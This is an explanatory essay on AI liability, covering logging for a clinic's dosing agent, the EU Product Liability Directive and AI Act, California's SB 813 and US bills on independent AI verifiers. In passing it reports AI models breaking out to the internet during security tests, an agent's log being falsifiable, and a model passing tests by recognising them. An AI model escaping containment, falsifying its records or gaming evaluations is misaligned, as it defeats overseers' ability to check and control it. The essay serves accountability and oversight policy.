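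A certificate of this kind is only as reliable as the records behind it, so its conditions should require keeping them. For every message, the clinic or vendor would store the complete interaction log, the version's fingerprint, and the name of anyone who read the reply before it went out. The certifier would keep its test messages and all the results. The vendor would also need a working copy of each version, and because developers retire old models, this requires the developer's cooperation.

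The OpenAI incident shows why a log's only copy should not be somewhere the agent can write to. The simplest protection is for both the agent and the system it acts on to record each action. If the prescription system keeps its own list of the agent's queries, an investigator can compare that list with the agent's log to find false entries.

Records must also be easy to search. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during security tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, and noticed them only when it was assembling material to share with METR. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. Like Tesla with its crash snapshot, Anthropic already had the evidence and found it because an outsider wanted to see the files.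 The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

The records should last longer than the time patients have to sue, which for an injured child can be many years. Because they contain medical details, storing them that long carries a privacy risk, so the certificate should say who may open them, and the patient should be on that list. The certifier could require the clinic to hand over the full log entry for any message within, say, 30 days of a patient's request. The patient would then know whether the mistake was in the record, the model or the vendor's software before having to decide whom to sue.

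## The European Union: breach of safety rules counts against the maker, compliance does not clear it

European law will soon require the makers of many AI systems to keep records like those behind the model certificate for the clinic's agent, such as logs, test results and a description of the version. A separate law on compensation, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines what happens in court when a maker breaks safety rules or won't produce its records. It replaces rules on defective products from 1985. As before, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can now presume the defect or the cause in several situations.

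The directive covers products that first go on sale or into use after December 8, 2026. The original date was December 9, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an AI system may soon come under the new ones, because an update or the system's own learning can change it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

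### Software is a product

American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product. The European Union's directive treats it as one. Its preamble adds that the rules cover AI systems, including those customers use over the internet, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

However, information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against an Austrian newspaper reader whose skin reacted badly to a horseradish dressing. A health column had told readers to leave it on for hours instead of minutes, but the court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The same defense looks weak for the vendor's message about tablets, because the vendor sold a program for telling patients the dose in their records, and the program did this wrongly.

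The vendor is the manufacturer of the agent, and the model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the patient can claim the whole amount from either. Neither can use a contract, such as the developer's license terms, to limit what it owes her. If the vendor is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorized representative. The clinic also counts as a manufacturer if it built the agent or had it built, presents the agent as its own by putting its name or trademark on it, or substantially modified it outside the vendor's control and then put it into use. Certifiers are not on the list of liable parties, so a claim against one, like those over the PIP implants, would still depend on national law.

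Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves, so if a screening program rejects a job applicant because of her age, she has no claim under the directive.

### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court weighs all the circumstances and considers what the general public is entitled to expect, rather than what the particular patient expected.

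One circumstance the directive lists for courts to consider is a product's ability to learn after sale. Under the directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. The court also considers other products that customers will foreseeably connect, so the vendor has to allow for a clinic with untidy prescription records. Foreseeable use includes some inattention, so the vendor should expect that a patient may follow a message without reading the label on the bottle. The vendor also cannot protect itself by adding a line to every message telling patients to check with their doctor, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

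The court also takes account of the product's instructions, the needs of its intended users, the relevant safety rules and any recall, although a recall does not create a presumption of defectiveness. A product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, can be defective because it failed to do so. The same would apply to a filter the vendor sold to catch wrong doses. If the vendor improves the agent after the accident, the better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

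The time when the product left the maker's control also matters. Software stays within the maker's control as long as the maker can supply updates. If a certifier tested the agent in March and the agent sent the wrong dose in June, the vendor is generally responsible for the June version.

### Making the defendant hand over evidence

After suing, a claimant can ask the court to order disclosure if she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from what it holds. A patient who receives a log of thousands of lines could ask for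 a readable account of the few that record how her message was produced.

Americans would recognize this duty as a limited form of discovery, but it is a large change in countries where each side mostly brings its own documents. The law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules.

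The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the vendor and the clinic holds the log, she would have to rely on national procedure or on her right under data protection law to a copy of her own data.

The evidence may also be gone before she sues. She has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety, providers of high-risk systems may in some cases delete logs after six months. A vendor cannot disclose logs it has lawfully deleted, and a court would probably not presume a defect because they are missing.

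### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence it had to disclose | A defect | The vendor has the log and won't produce it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The agent keeps no log, although the law requires one |
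| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The record has one tablet, and the agent tells the patient to take two |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | An overdose of a blood thinner is followed by bleeding |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Experts have the log but can't explain the agent's choice of words |

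The directive's rule on withheld evidence does not require bad faith, so it could have changed the Autopilot case in Florida, where Tesla failed to produce the crash snapshot and the claimants could not prove bad faith. Tesla could still have tried to rebut the presumption of a defect, and the court would have had little reason to apply it once the claimants recovered the file themselves.

A breach of safety requirements triggers the presumption only if the requirements are mandatory, so a vendor that lets a private certificate lapse does not trigger it. The preamble expressly counts it as a breach when a product lacks the legally required means to record its own operation. This helps people harmed by AI, because a missing log would otherwise hurt the claimant, who needs it, more than the maker.

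The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A wrong dose is less clear-cut. The patient would argue that an agent meant to report the prescribed dose has obviously malfunctioned if it reports a different one. The vendor would answer that nobody noticed anything wrong for six days. The patient has the better argument if the log shows that the record was correct, because the test is presumably whether the malfunction is plain once the facts are known.

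The rule for complex cases is the one most clearly aimed at AI. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she need not prove the difficulty or explain how the system causes it. She must also show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. This standard is considerably lower than the high degree of probability that many European courts normally demand, but a claimant with no log and no comparable incidents may still fail to meet it.

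The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but what that takes depends partly on national procedure. In Germany, a party rebutting a legal presumption normally has to prove the opposite, whereas a defendant in an American federal court usually needs only to produce evidence against it. A presumption of a defect could therefore help a patient in Munich much more than an identically worded one would help a patient in Chicago.

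### The defenses, and how updates narrow them

A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves one of a few listed facts, such as that it never put the product on the market. The developer of the model could argue that the defect lies in the vendor's design of the agent, not in the component it supplied. The vendor could not reduce its liability to the patient by pointing out that the clinic let messages go out unread, because a third party's conduct does not lower what the maker owes, though the patient's own carelessness can.

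A maker can also defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defense is of little use for software, because it fails if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as these were within the maker's control. An owner who ignores a safety update weakens their claim, but a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can't blame anyone else for an old version.

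The most disputed defense requires the maker to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was on sale or under the maker's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the maker knew, so a vendor that keeps updating its agent also has to keep up with research.

The vendor could hardly use this defense for a wrong dose, because developers have long known that language models misstate facts. It might have a better chance if the model behaved well in testing only because it recognized the tests, and no available method could have detected this. Countries may also exclude the defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

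Compliance with the law is a defense only if the legal requirement caused the defect. If a statute forced the vendor to use a misleading phrase and a patient took the wrong dose because of it, the vendor would not be liable. A vendor that met every requirement but shipped an agent that misreads prescriptions cannot use this defense, since no law required the misreading.

### What the AI Act requires, and who checks

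The AI Act will supply many of the mandatory requirements that claimants can use. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Others are part of products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure.

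Before selling a high-risk system, the provider goes through a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online guide to that part of the act, explains who assesses stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, sets the rules for products and the current dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
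|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in most listed fields, such as hiring or education | The provider itself | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider itself or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added to that check | August 2, 2028 |

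Most stand-alone systems, then, will have no certificate from an outside body. The provider reviews its own quality system, documentation and development process, and declares that it complies. A court should give that declaration about as much weight as the certification label an American carmaker puts on its own cars.

The rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment bodies in time. A system already on the market when its rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors therefore have some reason to launch early and change little, although under the liability directive they would still be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

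Notified bodies that already check medical devices may also check the AI inside them for now, if they have shown the required competence, but they must apply for a separate designation by January 28, 2028. The amended act divides these designations by technology, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging types such as agents. A vendor choosing a certifier for the clinic's agent should check that the certifier's designation covers the codes that apply to the agent.

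A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The provider of a system that keeps learning can avoid this by describing the changes in advance, as with the FDA's change control plans. Such changes could still make the agent defective, and the directive does not exempt the vendor for having planned them.

### A presumption for regulators, not against victims

A provider can also follow harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows the standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in another way, but then has to show that its method works.

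The first such standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system of an organization that provides AI. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. The standard took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company works, so following it does not establish that an agent reports doses correctly.

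When an authority inspects the provider, it must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, and show otherwise before it can treat the provider as having broken them. The AI Act does not extend this presumption to compensation claims, and its preamble leaves victims' rights under the product liability rules unchanged.

The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). A builder had used crushed rock under a youth center in Dublin, and minerals in the rock swelled and cracked the building. The seller relied on a European standard for such rock. The court held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding, under ordinary sales law, whether the rock was fit for its purpose. The case concerned a contract, but the same reasoning applies to injuries, because lawmakers created the presumption to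 let goods move freely between countries, not to settle disputes about the harm they do.

Conformity still helps a vendor in court, because the judge considers safety requirements when deciding what people were entitled to expect. Meeting standards also makes it harder for the patient to prove the breach she needs for that presumption of a defect. But she can prove a defect in other ways, and the directive does not require the court to presume that a compliant product is safe. By contrast, under the Texas statute that protected Honda, compliance creates a presumption in the maker's favor.

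### The clinic's patient, with the documents and without

Suppose the clinic is in Lithuania, which has already written the directive into its law, and the vendor launches the agent in fall 2028, after the AI Act's rules for medical devices take effect. The agent advises patients on doses, so the vendor would probably have to get it certified as a medical device.

In the first version, a notified body has certified the agent, and the vendor produces its risk file, test results and log within weeks of the court's order. The patient can't argue that the vendor withheld evidence or broke a safety rule. But the log shows that the agent retrieved "one" from the prescription record and wrote "two". She argues that this was an obvious malfunction or, failing that, that a defect is likely and nobody can explain how the model chose the word. If the court presumes a defect on either ground, it can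 also presume that the overdose caused her bleeding, since bleeding is the typical harm from such an overdose.

The vendor now has to rebut these presumptions, and its thick file is of limited use. The file shows that the vendor was careful, which would matter in a negligence claim. It may also show that the agent passed 5,000 tests, but an agent can pass them all and still make rare errors. Neither fact shows that patients should expect an agent to contradict their prescriptions now and then. Evidence that something else, such as another drug, caused the bleeding would help the vendor more. Without such evidence, the patient should win.

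In the second version, the vendor admits that it never made a risk file. Both the AI Act and the older law on medical devices require makers to manage and document risks to health, so the patient asks the court to presume a defect. The vendor replies that a missing document does not injure patients. The directive's text does not settle this, because its example of missing logging equipment concerns a feature of the product, whereas a risk file describes the maker's work. The patient's best answer is that the file records a process meant to find dangers like wrong doses, and that a vendor with no file has probably skipped the process. If the vendor did the analysis but lost the file, her argument is much weaker.

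The missing file matters most if the log is also unclear, for example because the clinic overwrote the prescription record that day and nobody can tell what the agent retrieved. In the first version, the patient might then be unable to show a malfunction and could lose. In the second, the court can still presume a defect, but she must persuade it that the bleeding is typical of that defect, which is hard when nobody knows what the defect is. The vendor may rebut the presumption with test results, but a company that never listed its risks will struggle to show that it tested for the right ones.

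The missing risk file would also raise questions about the notified body that issued a certificate without it. Under *Schmitt*, the PIP case, a notified body must act on evidence that a device may not comply, and a missing risk file is very clear evidence of that.

### The AI Liability Directive, and who objected to what

The patient's negligence claim against the clinic falls under national law, so none of this helps her with it. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make claims based on fault easier to prove.

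Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the injured person sued, if she had asked for it and been refused. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. If the claimant showed that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output had harmed her, the court would also have presumed that the fault led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The defendant could have rebutted this second presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only if the court found the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

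It would have given the clinic's patient only limited help. If the clinic had ignored the vendor's instructions and connected the agent to an outdated list of prescriptions, the court could have presumed that this caused the wrong dose. But her main complaint is that no nurse read the message, and that failure did not affect what the agent wrote. People whose harm the product liability directive does not cover, such as the rejected job applicant, lost more.

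BEUC, the umbrella organization of European consumer associations, thought the proposal too weak because victims would still have to prove someone's fault in a system they could not see into. It wanted liability without fault. Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

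Businesses still object to the new Product Liability Directive. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions of defect and cause. Participants at a roundtable in Brussels in March 2026 warned that countries would apply the law inconsistently and that litigation would increase. The criticism that the presumptions are vague is fair, since "excessive difficulties" and "likely" will mean little until courts have decided some cases. The stronger complaint, that the presumptions reverse the burden of proof, is overstated, because the claimant always has to establish something first. BEUC had wanted a full reversal for that reason.

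### Which countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by December 9, 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along, aiming to adopt theirs in the fall. France had only set up a working group between ministries, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain showed no public sign of progress.

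Countries may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, but differences are already appearing. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" test, which would let more claimants use the presumption for complex cases. It is up to the EU's highest court to decide whether they may do this. The *PLD implementation tracker* notes that the new disclosure duties and presumptions are hard to fit into Germany's existing law.

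A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Her court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it can't apply a presumption that national law rules out. She could sue the state for the loss its delay caused her, but she would have to prove that she would have won under the missing rules.

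## California's SB 813 and the American bills on verified AI

The European directive makes it easier for an injured person to prove a claim against a product's maker. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made such claims harder to win whenever a private body had certified the AI. Legislators removed nearly all the provisions that could change the result of a lawsuit before the bill became law in September 2026.

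### One bill, four rules

Senator Jerry McNerney created SB 813 by replacing the text of an older bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions, which treat injury claims in four different ways.

| Version | Effect on a claim | Who could use it | What would overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is an affirmative defense | Any defendant | Proof of intentional misconduct |
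| After the April 2025 hearing | The court presumes reasonable care | The developer of the AI | Admissible evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | None | Nobody | Not needed |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side | Not needed, since the ordinary burden of proof applies |

Under the first version of SB 813, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. A defendant could have escaped liability for injury or property damage by producing one document proving that the AI model or application was certified by an MRO at the time of the injury. If the clinic's agent had been certified, the patient would have lost to both the vendor and the clinic unless she could prove that they had acted intentionally.

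The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, called this "near total immunity". Its example was a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, and the only penalty in the bill was that the MRO might lose its designation. The analysis also said that companies using certified AI would be better off not looking for dangers, because knowledge of a danger could help a victim prove intent.

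The staff doubted that MROs would be strict, since they would compete for clients and could attract them by lowering their standards. Each MRO would audit its own independence, and the attorney general could not change the MRO's plan for certifying AI. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify as MROs, and counted itself among them.

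### Objections from lawyers, campaigners and industry

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary. A company that follows a good safety standard can already present this to a jury as evidence of care. The defense would therefore matter most when the MRO's standard was inadequate, and in those cases the victim should not lose.

Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. Its developer would keep the defense even if the attorney general was already taking action against the MRO, and the MRO against the developer, because the defense depended only on whether the certificate was in force on the day of the shooting.

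The technology industry also opposed the bill, though the letters quoted in the analysis object to its structure rather than the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce thought that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a trade group, wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead of creating new ones. The bill's registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics who argued that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a government agency.

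In response, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The change was larger than it may look, because the new presumption seems weaker than some California presumptions, which move the burden of proof to the other side. A victim could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption", which a patient suing for negligence needs anyway.

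The presumption also protected only the developer, so the clinic could not have used it. It concerned only the developer's care, so it would not have helped against a claim over the agent's design.

### How the presumption disappeared

The January 5, 2026 version had no clause on lawsuits. It renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and put them under a new state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that TechNet still opposed the bill, now partly because it "lacks clear incentives". Fathom compared the plan to accounting standards, the federal government's cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED certificate for green buildings. The comparison suggests that private standards can work without a liability shield. A LEED certificate does not protect a builder from liability if the roof collapses, and the cybersecurity frameworks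 were in use for years before Ohio attached a legal defense to them.

The California Senate passed SB 813 by a vote of 31–7. By June the bill had two tiers of standards, one for companies that met legal requirements and one for those that went well beyond them. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, lists the amendments the bill's author accepted there. One of them added the wording, now law, that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim.

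The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to set AI standards for health care, finance, transport and every other industry. Legislators then dropped the commission and both tiers and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, which runs administrative functions for the state.

### What "relevant to, but not conclusive of" means

The enacted clause gives a certificate the third of the five effects listed at the start, so a jury can hear about the audit and give it whatever weight it likes. A California judge can still exclude particular evidence that would confuse or unfairly influence the jury, but can hardly exclude audits in general, as Pennsylvania does in design cases. This is close to how the consumer lawyers described existing law in April 2025, so the clause will change little for most defendants.

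The clause can also help victims, because it makes an audit relevant whether or not the company passed. If an auditor told the clinic's vendor in March that nothing compared outgoing doses with the prescription record, and the agent sent the wrong dose in June, the patient would want the jury to see the report.

The clause covers audits "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer writes standards. It has to identify and consider existing ones when it sets the criteria for IVOs, and then publish the criteria. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a standard the agency only considered counts as one it identified. The clause also does not require the auditor to be an IVO, so designation may add little to an audit's legal value.

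The kind of audit matters more than who performs it. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Such an audit resembles a SOC 2 audit more than a test of the agent, so it would be more useful in a negligence claim than in a defect claim.

### What the state has to do by 2028

The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its application requirements and criteria and to develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The law sets no date for the first designation. Some coverage, including Stan, incorrectly gave January 2028 as the deadline for the state to certify verifiers.

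An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it examines. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result. This rule prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but a company could still choose its certifier and pay its fees, as the breast implant maker PIP did.

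The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must cover misleading audit reports, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and changes in its funding. It can redact trade secrets, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted report for five years.

Nobody has to hire an IVO. Ignoring a standard does not by itself make a company liable, and the agency must state on its website that publishing criteria does not mean California endorses any AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and gives January 1 as its effective date.

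A companion law regulates the auditors. Trade groups had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, with no standard procedures or rules of conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the legislature's response, a public registry that the same agency must open by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. They must give clients signed and dated reports, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers or audit companies in which they have a financial interest. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general.

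An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor can therefore apply for a job with the client soon after signing the report.

### Illinois, Ohio and Minnesota

Illinois considered a bill that offered protection without any verification. SB 3444 would have shielded developers of the most advanced models from claims over the largest disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish reports on its safety and security practices, and it would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill but later disavowed it, and the bill did not become law.

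This kind of liability shield does less for the public than the first version of SB 813, because the developer writes the report and no outsider has to check it. A careless developer could have kept its protection by publishing an accurate account of its weak precautions.

The Illinois legislature took a different approach in SB 315, which it passed in May 2026. The bill requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied. The auditor gets access to the records it needs, and the audit report must describe any material departure from the requirements and the company's reasons for it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker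 had signaled that he would sign it.

The committee's account of SB 315 mentions no protection from lawsuits in return for the audit. An SB 315 audit could help an injured person more than a certificate would, because it compares what the company promised with what it did. But a company with an undemanding plan can pass the audit every year.

Legislators in Ohio and Minnesota have also introduced IVO bills, and Connecticut has a pilot program. TechNet objects that developers may face conflicting "best practices" because such bills come out of different processes and assumptions. An American court usually applies the injury law of the state where the victim was hurt, so a developer with an Ohio certificate could not count on an Ohio defense if its agent injured someone in Nevada. For a company that sells in every state, a defense in one state is worth only a fraction of a national one, but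 the audit costs the same.

### The federal bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its product to serve a client and an error in the product harms that client. The developer would have to publish documents describing how the model performs and how it should behave, and keep them current. Like SB 3444, the bill would not require checks by an outside body. A developer would lose the protection for recklessness or willful misconduct.

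The RISE Act relies on a trained person to catch the AI's mistakes. If a nurse at the clinic had read the message before sending it, the developer might have been immune, and the patient's claim would have rested mainly on the nurse's error. Since nobody read it, the developer probably could not use the protection. This gives developers a reason to want a person checking messages, but it also moves liability to that person, even if they have only 20 seconds for each one.

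The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, requires verification and covers only catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

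Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The developer would have to open its unredacted records, systems and staff to the IVO, and the report would have to describe any material limits on access. The IVO would have seven days to report anything it learned that undermined an earlier favorable finding, and 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

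The adequacy standard is difficult to apply. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the IVO must weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of helping someone make a pathogen. The FDA makes a similar comparison for heart valves, but it has clinical trials and a known group of patients.

The section on IVOs protects the IVO, which could not be sued if a catastrophic risk materialized in a model it had assessed while licensed. It gives developers no defense in exchange for verification. The only exception to the IVO's immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies. Under that definition, the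 IVO must have acted for a wrongful purpose, without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

Other provisions narrow the exception further. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations has not committed willful misconduct. The victim gets no discovery until the court has ruled on the IVO's motion to dismiss, so she must describe the misconduct before she can see the IVO's files. Someone who lost only property has no claim, even if the IVO lied. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable because its auditors overlooked figures in front of them, but such carelessness would not make an IVO liable under this bill.

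Immunity is easier to justify for IVOs than in the PIP case. No IVO could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. Victims can also still sue the developer, a very large company, whereas PIP was bankrupt. But a liability cap like the SAFETY Act's would meet these concerns without protecting a grossly careless IVO. Under immunity, the main deterrent to carelessness is the loss of its license, and an IVO with one or two huge clients may fear losing a client more.

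The immunity would not cover ordinary cases. A wrong dose sent to one patient is not a catastrophic risk, so the clinic agent's certifier could still face a claim under state law.

Both federal bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The White House accord of September 2026 does not settle who may carry out assessments, which is the main question SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act address.

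### The case for trading protection for verification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed that government authorize and oversee private standards bodies. A developer that chose to meet their standards would be protected from injury claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The first version of SB 813 offered broader protection. Ball's version would not cover a claim by the clinic's patient if the agent simply misread her record, because no customer misused the model.

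Supporters argue that courts act only after someone is hurt and decide one case at a time, through juries that have never seen the technology, while legislatures write rules that are out of date within a year. They say private experts could revise their standards as models changed, and that a promise of legal protection would bring companies in without a mandate.

By July 2026, California legislators had put independent audits into at least half a dozen AI bills, but none of these requirements had become law. Legislators removed the audits from two bills that did become law, one on frontier developers and one on companion chatbots. They also removed them from a bill on children's chatbots, which the governor then vetoed. If mandates keep failing, a voluntary scheme that rewards participants may be the only verification available.

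Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose work on "regulatory markets" is an important source of the IVO idea, proposed a different form of private verification in a 2023 paper with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require companies to buy services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the outcomes, and a regulator whose clients missed them would lose its license. Because participation is mandatory, the plan does not need a liability shield to attract companies. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this model than SB 813 is.

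### The case against

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for more liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers liable for some harms without proof of carelessness, because victims can rarely identify the precaution that would have prevented an AI failure. He would also allow punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe. A developer could never pay for an actual catastrophe, he reasons, so the law has to make it pay for the risk earlier. A safe harbor would remove the smaller cases that his proposal depends on.

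A hypothetical example shows how a liability shield can weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1.5 million and cuts the chance of an accident causing $100 million in injuries from 5 percent to 1 percent. If victims win half of such cases, the safeguard saves the developer $2 million in expected damages, more than it costs. A presumption that lowers the victims' chances to 30 percent cuts the saving to $1.2 million, less than the safeguard costs, and a complete defense cuts it to zero.

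A certifier can make a safeguard a condition of the certificate, as a supporter would point out, but only if it has thought of that safeguard. The developer has less reason than before to take any other precautions, and with AI the unforeseen dangers may be the worst. The trade makes most sense for familiar risks with known remedies, such as wrong doses, and least sense for the catastrophic risks that its supporters often mention.

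Supporters also say that liability discourages useful products, since one large verdict, such as the $243 million one against Tesla, can frighten a whole industry. But companies kept selling driver assistance after that verdict, and the jury had heard about restrictions that a competitor had already adopted. A shield against punitive damages only, like the one Connecticut and Texas adopted for data breaches, could address this fear without leaving the patient to pay her own hospital bill.

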